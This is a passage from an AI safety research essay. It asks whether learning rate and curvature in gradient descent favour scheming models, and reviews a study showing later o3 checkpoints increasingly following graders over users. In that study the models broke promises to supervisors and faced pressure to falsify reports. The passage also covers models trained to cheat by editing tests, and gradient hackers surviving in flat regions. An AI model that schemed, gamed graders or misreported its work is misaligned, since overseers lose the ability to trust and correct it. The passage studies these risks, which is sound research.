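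Gradient descent also doesn't choose steps based on where they might lead later. An oscillation can carry the weights over a thin ridge, but it isn't biased towards a schemer on the far side, and it could equally carry them out of a region where the model schemes. A long jump would matter only if a schemer lay within reach and training then kept it.

Large steps therefore rule out a general proof of step 5, but they don't provide a mechanism that builds schemers. The routes without a barrier are a more serious problem for the locality argument, because they would work just as well with tiny steps.

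### Would a preference for low curvature favour schemers?

Training with large steps cannot settle where the curvature is too high. If schemers and honest models differed systematically in curvature, the learning rate could affect which of them training produces. There are plausible reasons to expect either one to have the higher curvature.

A schemer might have higher curvature because its good behaviour depends on a longer chain of reasoning. It has to hold a long-term goal, recognize that it is in training, infer what the evaluators want, and then do it. As a rough model, let each link be a weight and let the output be the product of all k weights, with a target of 1, so every link has to work. With squared error, the lowest possible sharpness at a minimum is k, so it rises from 2 for two links to 6 for six. On this picture, large steps would favour models that behave well for more direct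 reasons.

But a schemer might also be unusually robust. If a small change in the weights damaged one of its habits, it could notice the poor performance and use its planning to compensate, which would make the loss less sensitive to the weights. A schemer's exact final goal may also not affect its behaviour in training, since many different goals would lead it to behave well. The loss would then be completely flat along the directions that change the goal.

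Flatness of this last kind would not necessarily attract training, because the stability threshold depends on the largest curvature, not on the number of flat directions. A minimum with curvatures 50, 0 and 0 has the same sharpness as one with curvatures 50, 1 and 1, so gradient descent becomes unstable at the same learning rate near both. Random noise may still make it easier for training to enter the flatter minimum and harder to leave it.

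Flat regions could also protect a misaligned model that training has already produced. Conjecture points out that a gradient hacker might survive an entire run in an extremely flat region, because training would remove it so slowly. Better preconditioning would take away this protection, and Adam's rescaling may already reduce it.

To settle the question, researchers would need to find the lowest curvature at which schemers and honest models can each reach a given reward, with curvature measured in the way that suits the optimizer. Comparing the sharpness of one schemer and one honest model would not be enough, because the same behaviour can come with very different curvature. In the earlier example with minima along w₁w₂ = 1, every minimum computes the same function, but the sharpness is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). Researchers would also need to know whether training can reach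 the low-curvature versions of each kind of model, and whether the bias toward them is strong enough to outweigh small differences in reward.

That preference may be weak in practice. Adam can keep moving into sharper regions, and the learning rates in reinforcement learning are very low. Training also has other biases that could matter more. Schemers may have simpler goals, but they have to do extra reasoning about when to behave well, and Carlsmith thinks this disadvantage probably outweighs the advantage of simplicity. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* similarly argues that training is unlikely to favour programs that search through possible plans, because search uses too much computation and memory. It also notes that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic settings.

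A direct test would be to train the same model many times at different learning rates, on a task that a schemer-like model and an honest one could perform equally well, and count how often each kind appeared. No known experiment has done this or otherwise linked edge-of-stability dynamics to scheming.

### A gradual change during reinforcement learning

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides some evidence about how a related tendency develops during training. The study used four checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from a reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. It examined how far the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about what its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, would reward.

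Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, because a model told the grader's preference directly might recognize the test. The documents for one copy described a grader that prefers one coding style and users who prefer the opposite style. The documents for a second copy swapped the two preferences. If each copy uses its own grader's preferred style more than the other copy does, the model is following the grader over the users. The documents included the users' conflicting preference because a model trained only on the grader's preference might adopt it by assuming that users wanted the same thing.

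They repeated this with three coding styles and with other authorities, including OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Behavior changed much less in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The trend was clear on two of the four main evaluations and mixed on the other two.

A further test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its coding task only by using it. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded completing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other set the roles were reversed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

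| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference also grew in a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues then tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tasks by editing the tests. On short programming problems, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the shift rose from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so learning one way to get undeserved reward seems to have made the models more responsive to graders in general.

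These results count against the idea that partial forms of a bad disposition always score too badly to survive. The early o3 checkpoint was already somewhat sensitive to the grader, and further training strengthened this instead of removing it. But the run does not test Vendrov's fourth step, which requires developers to deliberately penalize half-competent manipulation. It also provides little evidence about barriers, because four checkpoints cannot show whether the change between them was smooth, and the tests measured behaviour, not the loss or reward along the path. The evidence for a trend comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks.

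A model can also side with the grader without scheming. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* treats reward-seeking and scheming as separate kinds of misalignment, and describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting high reward in the current episode. A schemer would want that reward only as a means to something later. Højmark and colleagues note that their measure cannot distinguish these motives, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching. In Carlsmith's account, training that favors simpler goals could gradually turn a reward-seeker into a schemer, while training that favors less reasoning could turn a schemer back into a reward-seeker.
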